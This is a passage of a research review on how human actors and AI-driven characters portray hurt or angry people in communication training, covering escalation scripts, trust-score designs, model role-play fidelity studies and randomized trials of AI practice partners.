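Toronto's right to stop is the easiest to use. An SP there can stop a scene simply because they feel uncomfortable, whereas an SP working under criteria may have to decide, while being insulted, whether the insult is bad enough. The Copenhagen fieldwork suggests that many SPs who were unsure would continue the scene. Even an SP with Toronto's right may still not speak up, so the facilitator should also be ready to stop the scene.

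The accreditation elements do not mention stopping a scene, but the full standards do, and programs must show at least two years of adherence to them. The omission may therefore make little difference in practice. Applicants must describe how they protect learners, staff and faculty as well as SPs.

In December 2025 the University of Toronto revised its rules again. It kept the right to stop and added that tutors should close the blinds during invasive examinations and make sure nobody enters without knocking. In both versions, the duties for these examinations include reporting incidents that compromise the learners' experience but not those that compromise the SP's, although tutors must check on the SP's well-being. Gaps like this may be one reason so little is known about mistreatment.

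Under ASPE practice 1.1.11, a program should support SPs who receive complaints after following its expectations. This could apply to in-character consequences, such as an actor walking out in role because the manager was abusive. Even if the facilitator had agreed to this response beforehand, the actor might need the program's support when the manager objects.

De-roling is widely recommended for SPs but poorly described. Iuul and colleagues point out that writers on simulation have described in more detail how learners leave a role. One technique from Last's interviews is for SPs to give feedback on what "this patient" felt, which separates the character from themselves. *Developing Simulated and Virtual Patients in Psychological Assessment* describes recruiting clinicians instead of professional actors, because actors were expected to find it hard to leave the roles of severely disturbed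 patients. The clinicians could withdraw at any time, and the paper reports no negative consequences from 294 simulations. There was no comparison group of actors, so the study can't show whether clinical training explains this result. Gormley and colleagues argue that SPs may bring their own experiences of trauma to a role, so programs should plan support in advance.

### Which protections still make sense for an AI employee

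These rules protect several groups, most obviously the SPs themselves. Toronto's rules treat SPs' well-being as more important than educational needs. If software plays the employee, protecting the SP is no longer a reason to stop the scene, setting aside whether AI systems could have welfare of their own. A designer who wants to stop it then has to show that stopping helps someone else.

Replacing the actor with software allows more realism in some respects. It would be wrong for a training program to ask an actor to absorb forty insults in a day and respond with fresh hurt to each one. Software can do that, so the scene can continue while the trainee tries to repair the damage. However, some simulators still involve a person. In systems such as Mursion, a human operator speaks for the animated characters, and a trainee who assumes that the character is software may abuse the operator without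 realizing it. Training programs should tell trainees whether a person is speaking for the character.

Another reason for protecting SPs is the effect on the learner. Toronto's rule that learners must treat an SP like a real patient protects the SP and also makes learners practice professional conduct. Kearney and colleagues' concern that students learn about power from simulated patients applies equally to simulated employees. This reason still applies without a human actor, provided that habits from the simulation carry over to work, which these studies of SPs did not test. It supports having the employee object realistically at least as strongly as it supports stopping the scene. A human SP may flinch or cover up without instruction, but the designer of an AI character has to make sure that it reacts.

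*Understanding disparities in simulation through minority stress theory* lists watching peers react in ways that reveal bias as a source of stress for learners from minority groups. If a manager mocks an AI employee's accent in front of a class, a classmate with that accent may be hurt as much as if an actor had played the employee. Protecting observers is a good reason to stop the scene in a classroom, but it would not apply in private practice unless the instructor later plays the recording to others.

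The institution also no longer has to look after the SP as a worker, but it still has duties to its trainees and staff, and to the people the characters represent. Lewis and colleagues also want cases to portray those people respectfully and avoid stereotyping marginalized groups. A course in which an AI employee from a minority group quietly accepts abuse could fall short of that standard even though no actor suffers.

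Trainees should have some of the protections that SPs have. A manager who was once bullied at work may want to refuse a scene with a hostile employee, and the Paris finding about personal experience helps explain why, although it concerned SPs and physical symptoms. De-roling also remains useful, because a manager who has just argued with a simulated employee may meet a real one ten minutes later. A short break could keep the irritation from carrying over.

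AI simulators need a substitute for the reports human SPs can make when they notice a case going wrong. Last's participants wanted programs to ask them what to change, and one was disheartened to see a case come back unaltered after a couple of years. An AI playing an employee will not tell the instructor after the session that the scene keeps provoking trainees into abuse, so someone has to review the records to find out.

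## Scripted escalation in actors and in AI characters

An actor playing an insulted employee may flinch without instructions but still needs to know how angry the employee can get and what would calm them down. Simulation teams settle this beforehand in an escalation script. Developers now build similar rules into AI characters, using software that tracks the character's mood or trust from one line to the next. These rules let a designer soften one part of a scene without removing the consequences of an insult. They work only if the model acts them out, and language models have a mixed record of playing difficult people.

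### What goes into an actor's script

A usable script has six parts. The right-hand column fills them in for the employee with the late reports.

| Part | What the writer decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting emotion | How the character feels when the trainee walks in | Nervous, expecting criticism |
| Triggers | Which trainee behavior makes things worse | Interruptions, blame, insults |
| Levels | What each stage looks and sounds like | Explaining, then curt answers, then silence |
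| Ceiling | The most intense behavior allowed | A raised voice, but no threats |
| Cues for calming | What brings the character down, and how much of it | A specific apology, or a real question about the delay |
| Exit | How the scene can end | Agreement on dates, or a walkout |

*Developing standardized patient-based cases for communication training* (Papanagnou, Klein and colleagues, 2021) shows how to write down a character's starting emotion. Actors played patients whom emergency doctors were sending home without a diagnosis. For each emotional state, such as reassured, confused or nervous, the team wrote a description, instructions for the conversation and sample lines. The nervous patient asks, for example, "Are you sure I'm not dying?" Closing comments gave the actor a way to end the scene if necessary. The instructions for the confused and nervous roles also limited escalation by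 ruling out hostile or aggressive behavior.

These characters hardly change, though. The confused patient's closing line expresses confusion no matter how well the doctor has explained things. That suits the team's purpose, an examination, because every doctor should face the same difficulty. But a manager who needs to learn how insults affect people has to practice with someone whose mood can change.

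### Two angry patients in Pittsburgh

The de-escalation workshop that Shenai and colleagues ran for medical students at the University of Pittsburgh shows how hard it is to script escalation. The team modeled its two patient roles on real patients. In the hospital scene, a patient with an infected heart valve wants to leave against medical advice and throws clothes into a bag while pacing and swearing. In the clinic scene, a patient demands a controlled drug for insomnia and shows anger through belittling remarks, interruptions and poor eye contact.

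Eleven SPs (actors who play patients) attended a four-hour training session. They rehearsed levels of escalation and discussed how students of different ability should make the patient more or less agitated. One rule was that the patient had to stay agitated while the student tried two de-escalation techniques. The team had noticed that scenes ending with the patient still angry made both student and actor uncomfortable, and the rule reduced the students' discomfort.

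The rule gave students a fairly dependable way out of the escalation, and several thought the patient calmed down too quickly. One was "not sure if that was because the conversation was going well or not", a doubt that arises when a character's behavior depends only weakly on what the student says.

The actors also found it hard to stay highly agitated and were unsure when to start rewarding the student's skill. In the twelve recordings Shenai and colleagues reviewed, the hospital patient stayed agitated throughout, but the clinic patient calmed down much faster. The team then added a sample script and more detailed suggestions for staying angry, and told the actors that an agitated person sometimes needs to hear something two or three times before they take it in. They also required every actor in the hospital scene to flare up again over wanting a cigarette, which some had previously left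 out. They limited each actor to two or three encounters in a row, for the actor's sake and because the portrayal suffered otherwise.

Of the 125 students who gave feedback, 86% gave the activity an A, but nobody formally assessed their de-escalation skills. The revised advice about repetition seems right for the insulted employee too. If the employee cheers up at the first "sorry", the manager may conclude that an apology is enough to make up for an insult.

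Students in Pittsburgh were trying to calm a patient who was already angry, so the script mainly had to specify how the patient would calm down in response to skill. A script for abuse by trainees needs the same detail about how the character escalates, including how they react to a first insult, a repeated insult, and an insult that follows an apology.

### From written rules to a tracked state

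The simplest AI version is a plain-language escalation script in the role instructions. *A Large Language Model-Based Simulation Protocol Using ChatGPT* describes one for new intensive-care nurses. ChatGPT plays a mother whose 22-year-old son arrived four hours earlier after a car accident. She refuses to leave although visiting hours have ended. Empathic replies should lower her hostility, while defensive, dismissive, confrontational or overly technical ones should raise it. At every turn, the model has to judge the nurse's reply and infer the mother's current level of anger from the conversation.

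Teachers can write such rules without knowing how to instruct a model. In *Designing VR Simulation System for Clinical Communication Training*, Zhu, Cheerman and colleagues (2025) give them a form for describing the patient's history, scoring personality traits from 1 to 5, and setting out a series of events, each with a trigger and an action by the character. A teacher could, for example, have the patient walk out when insulted. Developers then convert the form into instructions. One planned patient is aggressive or rude, but the team had not yet evaluated the system.

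A trigger either fires or doesn't, whereas resentment usually builds up over several remarks. Other systems therefore give the character a state that the software updates at every turn. *EmoPatient* (Wu, Du et al., 2026) simulates people with advanced cancer who have just heard a bad prognosis. One language model plays the patient, and a second, the *emotion director*, reads the latest exchange, estimates the patient's condition and sets two targets for the next reply, each from 1 to 5. *Intensity* is how strongly the patient expresses emotion, and *stability* is how composed and coherent the patient remains. The director also adds a short note about tone, and the patient model then writes the reply. Because the scales are separate, an insulted employee could say forcefully that the remark hurt and still speak in complete sentences.

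Wu and colleagues ran 15-turn conversations between a model playing the physician and 20 patients built from anonymized hospital records. They compared the director with two simpler versions, one with only the patient's profile and one with a fixed description of likely emotions. GPT-5-mini rated the conversations from 1 to 5. When GPT-4o-mini played the patient, the rating for emotional breakdown was 2.00 with the profile alone, 2.72 with the fixed description and 3.52 with the director. For shock the ratings were 2.45, 3.03 and 3.70. Two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.0, showed as much shock with the fixed description as with the director.

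These ratings measure the amount of emotion more than its realism. A 5 means that an emotion dominates the patient's replies, so a simulator whose patients were always distraught would score very well. No clinicians judged whether real patients would react this way. For training about abuse, it matters more whether the patient would treat a kind physician differently from a cold one. The test can't show this because the simulated physician followed the same instructions in every conversation.

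*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026), a November preprint, describes a simulated patient whose trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays level when the clinician is neutral, and falls when the clinician is dismissive. Each hidden fact in the patient's profile has a trust threshold and a condition, such as a relevant question. Until the clinician meets both, the software withholds the fact from the model that writes the patient's lines, so the model's tendency to be helpful cannot lead it to reveal the fact early.

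A separate algorithm chooses how the patient behaves. It combines seven feelings, four stances toward the clinician, eight kinds of reply and three strengths, which makes 7 × 4 × 8 × 3 = 672 possible behaviors. While learning, it gives each behavior a score:

score = expected rating + α × uncertainty

The expected rating comes from an evaluator's ratings of earlier replies in similar situations. The second term favors behaviors that the algorithm has seldom tried, and α sets how strongly it does so. The algorithm then picks a behavior at random, with higher-scoring behaviors more likely to be chosen. Because it learns from ratings, the evaluator's judgment limits how good its patients can be. If the evaluator wrongly rates courteous replies as realistic, the algorithm will learn to produce courteous patients.

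Mohta and colleagues' simulated psychiatric patient is still in development, and they report no test results. But its design comes closest of these to what a simulator for abusive trainees needs, because what the trainee can find out depends on how the trainee behaves.

### Police encounters, by keyword and by example

Judging a trainee's manner with a language model takes computing time. In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) criticize an earlier police simulator, the Adaptive De-escalation Trainer, for taking more than four seconds to reply. The prototype changes the character's mood when it detects certain phrases. For each scenario, experts list empathetic phrases that should calm the character and confrontational phrases that should not. The resulting emotional score alters the pitch and speed of the character's voice.

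Three officers each had one conversation with the character and rated its response to their tactics at 5.3 out of 7. But they used a listed calming phrase before only two of its replies, and a confrontational phrase before none. Both replies that followed a calming phrase were positive, but so were 75% of the 24 replies that followed no listed phrase. The pilot therefore barely tested whether the character responds differently to good and bad handling.

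Keywords would also miss many of the hurtful things managers say. Software can easily catch "you're useless", but not "I suppose I should have expected this from you", which contains no offensive word. A manager who quoted a colleague's insult to condemn it would also wrongly lose trust.

Hasan and colleagues instead trained models on real encounters. From about 5,000 videos on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, they kept 1,500 that showed police dealing with civilians and became tense enough to include. The encounters last 18 minutes on average. They retrained five small language models on transcripts of 1,350 encounters and kept the other 150 for testing. At each turn of the test, a model received the officer's actual words and wrote the civilian's reply.

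Before retraining, the simulated civilians were implausibly polite. When told to step out of the car, the civilian played by Qwen 2.5 answered, "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request." After retraining, the civilian answered, "I ain't getting out!" and demanded to know the reason for the stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the models' realism on a 100-point scale, and Qwen's score rose from 35.4 to 62.1. The other four models gained between 18.5 and 28.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that received a few examples but no retraining, scored 55.4.

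A police de-escalation instructor and a crisis intervention expert rated replies in 12 scenarios without knowing which model had written them. They gave the retrained Qwen 4.28 out of 5 and Gemini 3.90, while the two models without retraining scored below 2.31. This is the best-supported realism result among these systems because the experts' ratings agreed with the automated scores.

Even so, it measures how closely the characters resemble the people in the videos. The team selected encounters for tension, and people are more likely to post a dramatic traffic stop than a dull one, so a civilian played by the retrained model might become hostile to a courteous officer too readily. Hasan and colleagues partly addressed this by having another model play the officer, and the retrained Qwen's civilians calmed down more often than the other models' did. The team leaves open whether practice with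 such characters improves officers' decisions. Meetings between managers and staff would be harder to simulate this way, because few companies publish recordings of managers insulting employees.

### A trust score for the employee with the late reports

Suppose the software gives the employee a trust score from 0 to 10. All the numbers in this example are invented. Trust starts at 6, an insult costs 3 points, an apology restores 1, and the employee leaves once trust is down to 2:

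new trust = old trust − 3 for an insult + 1 for an apology

When the manager says "you're useless, stop talking", trust falls to 3. The employee stays but stops explaining. An apology raises trust to 4, which only partly repairs the damage. If the manager then insults the employee again, trust drops to 1 and the employee walks out.

The employee will sit through a second insult only if the manager has first brought trust back to 6. A manager could do that by simply saying "sorry" three times. The script should therefore count only one apology per insult and make the manager earn the other two points, perhaps by asking what caused the delay and then letting the employee finish the answer.

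A threshold like those of Mohta and colleagues gives the insult another consequence. Suppose the employee will mention the fault in the reporting system only if the manager asks about the cause and trust is at least 5. A manager who asks at the start hears about the fault, but one who insults the employee, apologizes and then asks does not, because trust has reached only 4. The manager misses the explanation even if the employee keeps a neutral face throughout, as many real employees would.

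A designer worried about a fragile trainee can adjust several parts of this script. The table applies to a version in which the manager delivers two insults without apologizing.

| Version | After the first insult | After the second | Cost of the second insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Trust 3; the employee snaps back and stops explaining | Trust 0; the employee storms out | The conversation |
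| Lower ceiling | Trust 3; the employee quietly says the remark hurt and stops explaining | Trust 0; the employee leaves without raising their voice | The conversation |
| Gentler exit | Trust 3; as in the original | Trust 0; the employee asks to continue tomorrow with someone from human resources | Today's conversation, and its privacy |
| Pause at 3 | Trust 3; a coach steps in, and the scene resumes at 3 | Trust 0; the employee storms out | The conversation |
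| Trust cannot fall below 3 | Trust 3; the employee stops explaining | Trust 3; nothing changes | Nothing |
| Insults cost nothing | Trust 6; the employee keeps explaining | Trust 6; the employee keeps explaining | Nothing |

Lowering the ceiling on escalation changes only what the trainee sees and hears. An insult still reduces the employee's trust by the same amount, and the employee withholds the same facts. With a gentler exit, the employee leaves without slamming the door, but the meeting still ends. Both changes protect the trainee while keeping the consequences of abuse, and for some employees they are also more realistic.

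A well-meaning designer might choose the version in which trust cannot fall below 3, because it keeps the employee in the room. The first insult still lowers trust, but after that the manager can say anything without lowering it further. A pause can cause a similar problem if the software resets trust to 6 when the scene restarts.

Fixed numbers also make the scene predictable. A manager who has played it twice may learn that the employee always tolerates one insult. Varying the starting level of trust makes this harder to predict. In a session where trust starts at 5, a single insult lowers it to 2 and the employee leaves at once. An insult is still always worse than a civil interruption.

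### Whether models soften characters unasked

A trust score of 3 has no effect if the model goes on writing cheerful lines. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how faithfully models play characters who are not nice. They chose 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four levels: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains. Each model received a profile and a scene, with the instruction to perform as an expert actor. Another model looked for lapses, meaning words or actions that did not fit the character, and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The fidelity score was

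S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the lapse ratings, M is the worst single rating and T is the number of turns the character spoke.

Fidelity averaged 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The pattern was consistent across models, but in conversations of equal length, the gap between paragons and villains amounts to little more than one extra minor lapse per character.

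Most of the decline in how well the models played characters came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. An employee who is hurt by an insult is a flawed but good character, a type the models played almost as well as heroes. The decline matters more for employees who hide their anger and wait to get even, a reaction that *Is It Me or You?* measured among people with abusive bosses. Of the villains' traits, the models portrayed hypocrisy and deceit worst.

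Some failures were too aggressive rather than too soft. In one scene, two scheming rulers should have probed each other with charm and suspicion, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats. An AI employee with this fault would yell at the manager where a real one might smile and start looking for another job. The manager would notice the yelling but would not learn to recognize when an employee is hiding discontent.

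Yi and colleagues attribute poor villain portrayals to safety training, partly because some of the most capable general assistants played villains badly. GLM-4.6, which ranked tenth on a popular chatbot leaderboard, scored highest as a villain, at 2.96, while Claude Opus 4.1 ranked near the top of that leaderboard and scored 2.48. This evidence is suggestive, but the models differ in many ways besides safety training. Isolating its effect would require comparing versions of one model with and without it. Letting the models reason before answering did not improve their villains.

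Some newer models seem to err in the opposite direction. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 21 interviews between clinicians and human SPs about respiratory complaints. They gave the clinicians' lines to ten models and compared the models' replies with the SPs' replies. A program that sorts text by emotion labeled 69% of the SPs' replies neutral. The models' share was 18 percentage points lower on average (11 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 for GPT-5.2), and they expressed more fear, disgust and sadness.

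Models therefore do not always make characters placid by default. The comparison is weaker evidence about reactions to insults, because these clinicians were asking about coughs and the team did not check the program's labels against human judgment. The program may have labeled some talk of phlegm as "disgust." A model can also express a lot of distress about an illness and still forgive a rude doctor immediately.

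### An even-tempered assistant as someone who is hurt

Companies generally train assistants to stay polite when a user insults them. The same model can still play a wounded employee, just as a calm novelist can write a distraught character. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the same GPT-4o-mini showed far more emotional breakdown when the director guided it, because better instructions brought out an ability it already had.

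The assistant's manner can carry over into the character. When an officer shouted at a civilian to stop resisting, the civilian played by the untrained Qwen replied in the tone of a help desk, "Please calm down. I am not resisting." Instructing the model never to break character would not fix this, because it is still playing the civilian, only in the wrong voice.

The character also has to stay hurt. Suppose the manager follows the insult with, "Anyway, when can I have the reports?" A helpful assistant would give a date, whereas a hurt employee might give one curtly and would volunteer nothing else. A tracked score helps because the software can tell the model at every turn that trust is still 3. In the system by Mohta and colleagues, the model that writes the patient's lines receives only the last 12 exchanges and a short summary of what the patient has disclosed. In a long meeting, the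 model would lose access to an early insult unless the state preserved it. Their algorithm also takes into account whether a behavior continues the previous turn's feeling and stance, which should make sudden forgiveness less common.

AI characters also have difficulty being brief. The human SPs studied by Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues averaged 13 words a turn, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36. All ten models used fewer fillers and hesitations than people did. Someone who has just been insulted may say only "Right. Okay.", so a model that describes feeling devalued in three fluent sentences doesn't sound hurt.

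Designers can check for all this before trainees use the simulator. They can run the scene a hundred times with the insult and a hundred times with a civil interruption, then show readers the employee's third reply after that point and ask which version it came from. If the readers do no better than chance, the insult has no noticeable effect on the employee by the third reply. No such test with an abusive trainee has been reported for any of the systems described above.

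### A harder character is not always a better lesson

Trainees may not find a difficult character useful, even when the portrayal is faithful. In *When Avatars Have Personality* (Dollis, Brito and colleagues, 2025), four physicians talked in virtual reality with two AI patients, for up to five minutes each. One was a talkative, anxious woman with acid reflux, and the other was a reserved, calm man with dengue fever. Three of the four physicians found the man harder to communicate with. Yet the physicians tended to disagree that the harder patient was more memorable or instructive, with an average rating of 2.0 on a five-point scale.

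Three of the four physicians also thought the woman seemed more human. Dollis and colleagues suggest that the man's short answers seemed artificial, which made his difficulty seem artificial too. With only four physicians, this is just a hunch worth testing. The patients also differed in sex, race and illness, the harder one was not hostile, and nobody measured what the physicians learned.

The team's larger test, which used no human participants, gives the hunch some support. They simulated 500 consultations with five personalities, and a model rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply matched the intended personality and a wrong one chosen at random. Talkative, anxious patients scored 4.65 for the right personality and 2.21 for the wrong one. Reserved, irritable patients scored 3.04 and 3.08, so their replies fit the intended personality no better than a wrong one. The replies of reserved,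 distrustful patients fit the wrong personality better, with scores of 1.92 for the right one and 3.18 for the wrong one.

The employee who withdraws after an insult is a reserved and distrustful character. In a typed conversation, a manager could easily blame a reply like "Fine." on a weak program instead of a damaged relationship. A voice would help, and so might a line of description, such as one saying that the employee has stopped taking notes and is looking at the door.

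Some trainees want to control how difficult the character is. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different*, interviewed 12 medical students and ran design workshops with them. The students wanted to choose the patient's personality and emotional reactions, and to switch between a friendly mode with prompts and a more demanding one. They also wanted signs during the scene that the patient's trust was changing. The study did not test whether these features improve learning.

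Letting an anxious manager choose a lower limit on the simulated employee's escalation has an advantage over lowering it secretly, because the manager then knows that the employee is going easy on them. When the employee realistically goes silent, a visible trust score could show the manager the harm behind the silence. But a manager who watches the score may stop watching the employee, and a user who is testing boundaries may try to lower the score as fast as possible. It would make sense to hide the score on the first attempt and show it on the replay, next to the line that lowered it.

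## Randomized trials of practice with AI partners

A tracked trust score can make an AI employee react differently to an insult than to a civil interruption, but only a trial with trainees can establish whether they learn from the difference. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* provides the closest evidence. It reports a Stanford team's test of AI patients on CARE, the team's platform for practicing counseling. The patients resisted one common fault of novice counselors but did not react to another.

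### Ninety-four counselors and three patients

The team recruited 94 people in the United States and Britain with a background in psychology, social work, nursing or counseling and less than a year's counseling experience. In a single 75-minute session, each participant chatted by text with three AI patients. They first took a ten-minute test of their initial skill with a man who was lonely over the holidays, then practiced for 20 minutes with a veteran who wanted to see his children again, and then took a final ten-minute test with a young adult who had low self-esteem.

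The researchers randomized only the middle part. One group just practiced, while the other could also read AI feedback on each message after sending it. The feedback pointed out strengths and weaknesses, explained what the counselor should aim for, and suggested different wording.

Software assessed whether each message in the two test conversations showed strong empathy, a strong reflection (restating something the patient has conveyed) or a strong question, and whether it contained a suggestion that needed improvement. The table shows how the share of each kind of message changed between the tests, in percentage points, with d in brackets.

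| Share of messages with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (−0.52) | +5.4 (0.23) | 15 (0.72) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36) | 4.1 (0.22) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 (−0.39) | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

Cohen's d gives each change in standard deviations. The change in empathy differed by 0.72 standard deviations between counselors who received feedback and those who practiced alone. If the changes follow a bell curve, the average counselor with feedback did better than about 76% of those who practiced alone. On the same assumption, the d of −0.52 for counselors who practiced alone means that roughly 70% of them became less empathic.

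Only the difference in empathy is statistically reliable. Counselors who received feedback improved their reflections and questions, but those who practiced alone also improved a little, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that feedback protected empathy, but much weaker evidence that it taught the other skills. The software matched human labels for empathy in 81% of messages, about as often as the experts agreed with one another, but the team had tuned it on those same messages.

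The counselors who practiced alone did not notice the decline. Their confidence in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings rose by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7.

### Why empathy may have fallen

One of the CARE team's two explanations is that counselors adapted to how the simulated patients behaved. The patients had instructions to resist advice, and both groups made fewer poor suggestions, whether or not a coach pointed them out. But the patients responded the same way to empathic and unempathic messages, so counselors practicing without a coach had no sign that empathy was worth the effort.

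The other explanation is that the last patient was less open about feelings, so counselors asked for information instead. Everyone met the patients in the same order, so the change of patient may have caused part of the decline. It can't explain the gap between the groups by itself, because the counselors with feedback met the same reserved patient and did not become less empathic. But it could explain why empathy fell in the group without feedback instead of staying level. The last patient may also have invited less advice, which could explain the drop in poor suggestions.

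The counselors' comments are consistent with the idea that they learned from the AI patients' reactions. One counselor suggested that a patient speak to a religious leader and kept to that suggestion because the patient was open to it, although the coach had proposed something else. A manager whose AI employee takes an insult cheerfully can likewise point to that reaction when a coach objects.

Another counselor thought the endless refusals were unrealistic because most people would praise the idea just to end the discussion. If so, a more realistic patient might have taught less, because feigned agreement would have hidden that the advice was unwelcome, just as an employee's silence hides the harm done by an insult.

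Managers who practice with simulated characters who forgive abuse might become less courteous, as the counselors became less empathetic, but the trial does not prove this. The researchers randomized the feedback and gave everyone the same patients, so it is unclear whether patients who became warmer when shown empathy would have prevented the decline. The counselors were also trying to help, and failing to show warmth is different from attacking someone. The researchers tested them minutes after practice, so the decline might not have lasted.

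The researchers did randomize feedback, and that result is more encouraging for designers who want a gentle character. Counselors who received feedback stayed empathic even though their patients were just as unresponsive. Good feedback may therefore make up for much of what a forgiving character fails to teach. The researchers conclude that a patient's reactions may be enough to discourage a bad strategy, but that people seem to need feedback with a concrete alternative to adopt a better one. By this reasoning, a simulated employee who walks out could teach a manager to stop insulting people without teaching the manager how to interrupt them.

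Feedback also has risks for a struggling trainee. One counselor received suggestions on six of seven messages and concluded that "nothing's ever going to be right for this AI". If a coach comments on every clumsy phrase, the trainee may take a serious objection to an insult as just one more complaint.

### Rules that counselors wrote for the patients

The CARE patients resisted advice because experienced counselors had written rules for them. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A counselor recalls a difficult case and chats with an AI patient based on it. The counselor can praise, criticize or rewrite any reply, and a language model turns this feedback into a general rule, such as "Respond to encouraging words with hesitation, doubting their significance". The counselor can then rewind the last reply and see whether the new version is more lifelike.

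Twenty-five counselors each created one AI patient from a written scenario alone and another with added rules. They rated the patients with rules as more authentic and closer to real cases. Patients without rules were too articulate and too cooperative, even when the scenario described them as reluctant.

In early tests, Louie and colleagues found that 55 of 276 replies from GPT-4 broke a rule or sounded unnatural. Sometimes the model applied a rule at the wrong time, such as hesitating when nobody had offered encouragement. To fix this, the team broke each rule into yes-or-no questions, checked which of them applied, and had the model rewrite any reply that failed. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but designers should still test for them.

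Experts can also write only the reactions they think of. In the CARE trial, the rule about encouraging words may even have discouraged empathy, if the patients responded to warmth with doubt. An experienced manager could use the same method to make the employee with the late reports answer an insult curtly, as a real employee would, instead of with cheerful thanks. But the rules would also need to cover how the employee responds to courtesy, or the employee may be curt with everyone.

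*Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) describes a simulated patient who misuses alcohol. The patient's inner state, which includes a sense of control and confidence about resisting cravings, can change after every message from the counselor. A dashboard later shows counselors how their remarks changed the patient. Professional and student counselors found the system usable and were satisfied with it, but that does not show what they learned from it.

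### Trials in other kinds of conversation

In *Rehearsal* (2024), Shaikh and colleagues used language models to let people practice resolving conflicts. Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) say in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* that such work focuses more on strategy than on fear or confidence. They built an AI coach that plays the user's boss and tested it with people preparing to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off.

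Other teams have run trials on everyday support and clinical communication. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to comfort AI characters with troubles such as a missed promotion (*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*). Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used a virtual patient, a woman with incurable lung cancer (*Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*). Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026) added AI patients to the ordinary teaching at a British medical school (*Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*). Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues (2025) compared AI patients with actors (*Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation for Teaching Consultation Skills*).

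| Trial | Learners and comparison | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 US adults, all practicing with AI; an AI coach, short videos, both or neither | Empathic wording, scored by a language model: the coach added 0.98 standard deviations, videos 0.55, both 1.26 | Same session |
| Haut and colleagues | 51 clinicians and students; 30 minutes of AI practice with feedback, or of reading | Conversations with actors, rated from 0 to 1: up 0.15 with AI, 0.06 with reading | Same day |
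| Wang and colleagues | 50 medical students; ordinary teaching with or without three months of AI practice | Examiners' scores: up 11.0 points with AI, 6.1 without; the difference could be chance | End of the three months |
| Tyrrell and colleagues | 378 medical students; a session with AI patients and one with actors, in random order | Self-rated skill on a ten-point scale: up 1.14 with AI, 1.50 with actors | Straight after each session |
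| Duddu and colleagues | 267 people with work experience; the AI coach, ChatGPT or a handbook | Self-rated fear fell most with the coach; self-rated empowerment rose most with the handbook | Same session |

Practice without coaching also did little in the trial by Kumar and colleagues. Over three short conversations, 2.9% of participants without coaching improved by more than measurement error could explain and 1.6% got worse. With the AI coach, 21.6% improved. Unlike in the CARE trial, practice alone brought no general decline in empathy, so practicing with AI doesn't inevitably reduce it.

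The coach's measured effect was large partly because the coach taught the same six behaviors that the scoring model counted. However, 150 independent raters also tended to prefer the higher-scoring conversations. Participants judged their own performance poorly. After their conversations, 87% said they had clearly shown understanding, but their scores supported this in only 9% of cases. If managers are equally unaware of how they come across, they will need to learn it from the employee's reaction or from a coach.

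Haut's trial has the most convincing outcome, because human raters scored participants' conversations with human actors without knowing which training each participant had received. The AI group improved from 0.52 to 0.67, and the comparison group from 0.59 to 0.65. Some of the AI group's larger gain may be catching up, since it started lower. The AI group also received both practice and feedback, so the trial can't separate their effects. One participant said of the virtual patient, "I tried new strategies because there was no risk of hurting a real patient". That freedom is valuable, but it also lets a trainee test boundaries with an insult.

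The longest trial, by Wang and colleagues, was inconclusive. The estimated extra gain from AI practice was 4.4 points, with an interval from −13.6 to 22.4, so either substantial benefit or substantial harm is possible. The team suggests that the AI patient gave students too few emotional cues to respond to. This explanation resembles the CARE team's account of unresponsive patients, and neither has been tested. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial in which 56 students learned to take medical histories. Those who practiced with GPT-simulated patients later scored 86.8 in a clinical examination, compared with 73.6 for those who used conventional roleplay.

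Tyrrell's students rated their progress slightly higher after working with actors, but the actor sessions also included a tutor and several fellow students. The sessions taught basic history taking and left out upset or angry patients, whom the team considered too advanced for these students. The result is therefore little evidence of whether actors or AI are better at portraying someone who is hurt.

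A classroom follow-up to CARE shows why ratings cannot replace a test of skill. In the *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, 25 psychotherapy students practiced with AI patients over five weeks. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four kinds of review. Students gave the highest rating, 5.9 out of 7, to comparing their own lines with the AI's suggestions. But they asked fewer strong questions in the session after this kind of review than in the session after the most basic kind. The researchers suggest the students may have been trying other strategies. Seventeen of the 25 also wanted feedback from the patient's perspective.

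### Negotiation and management

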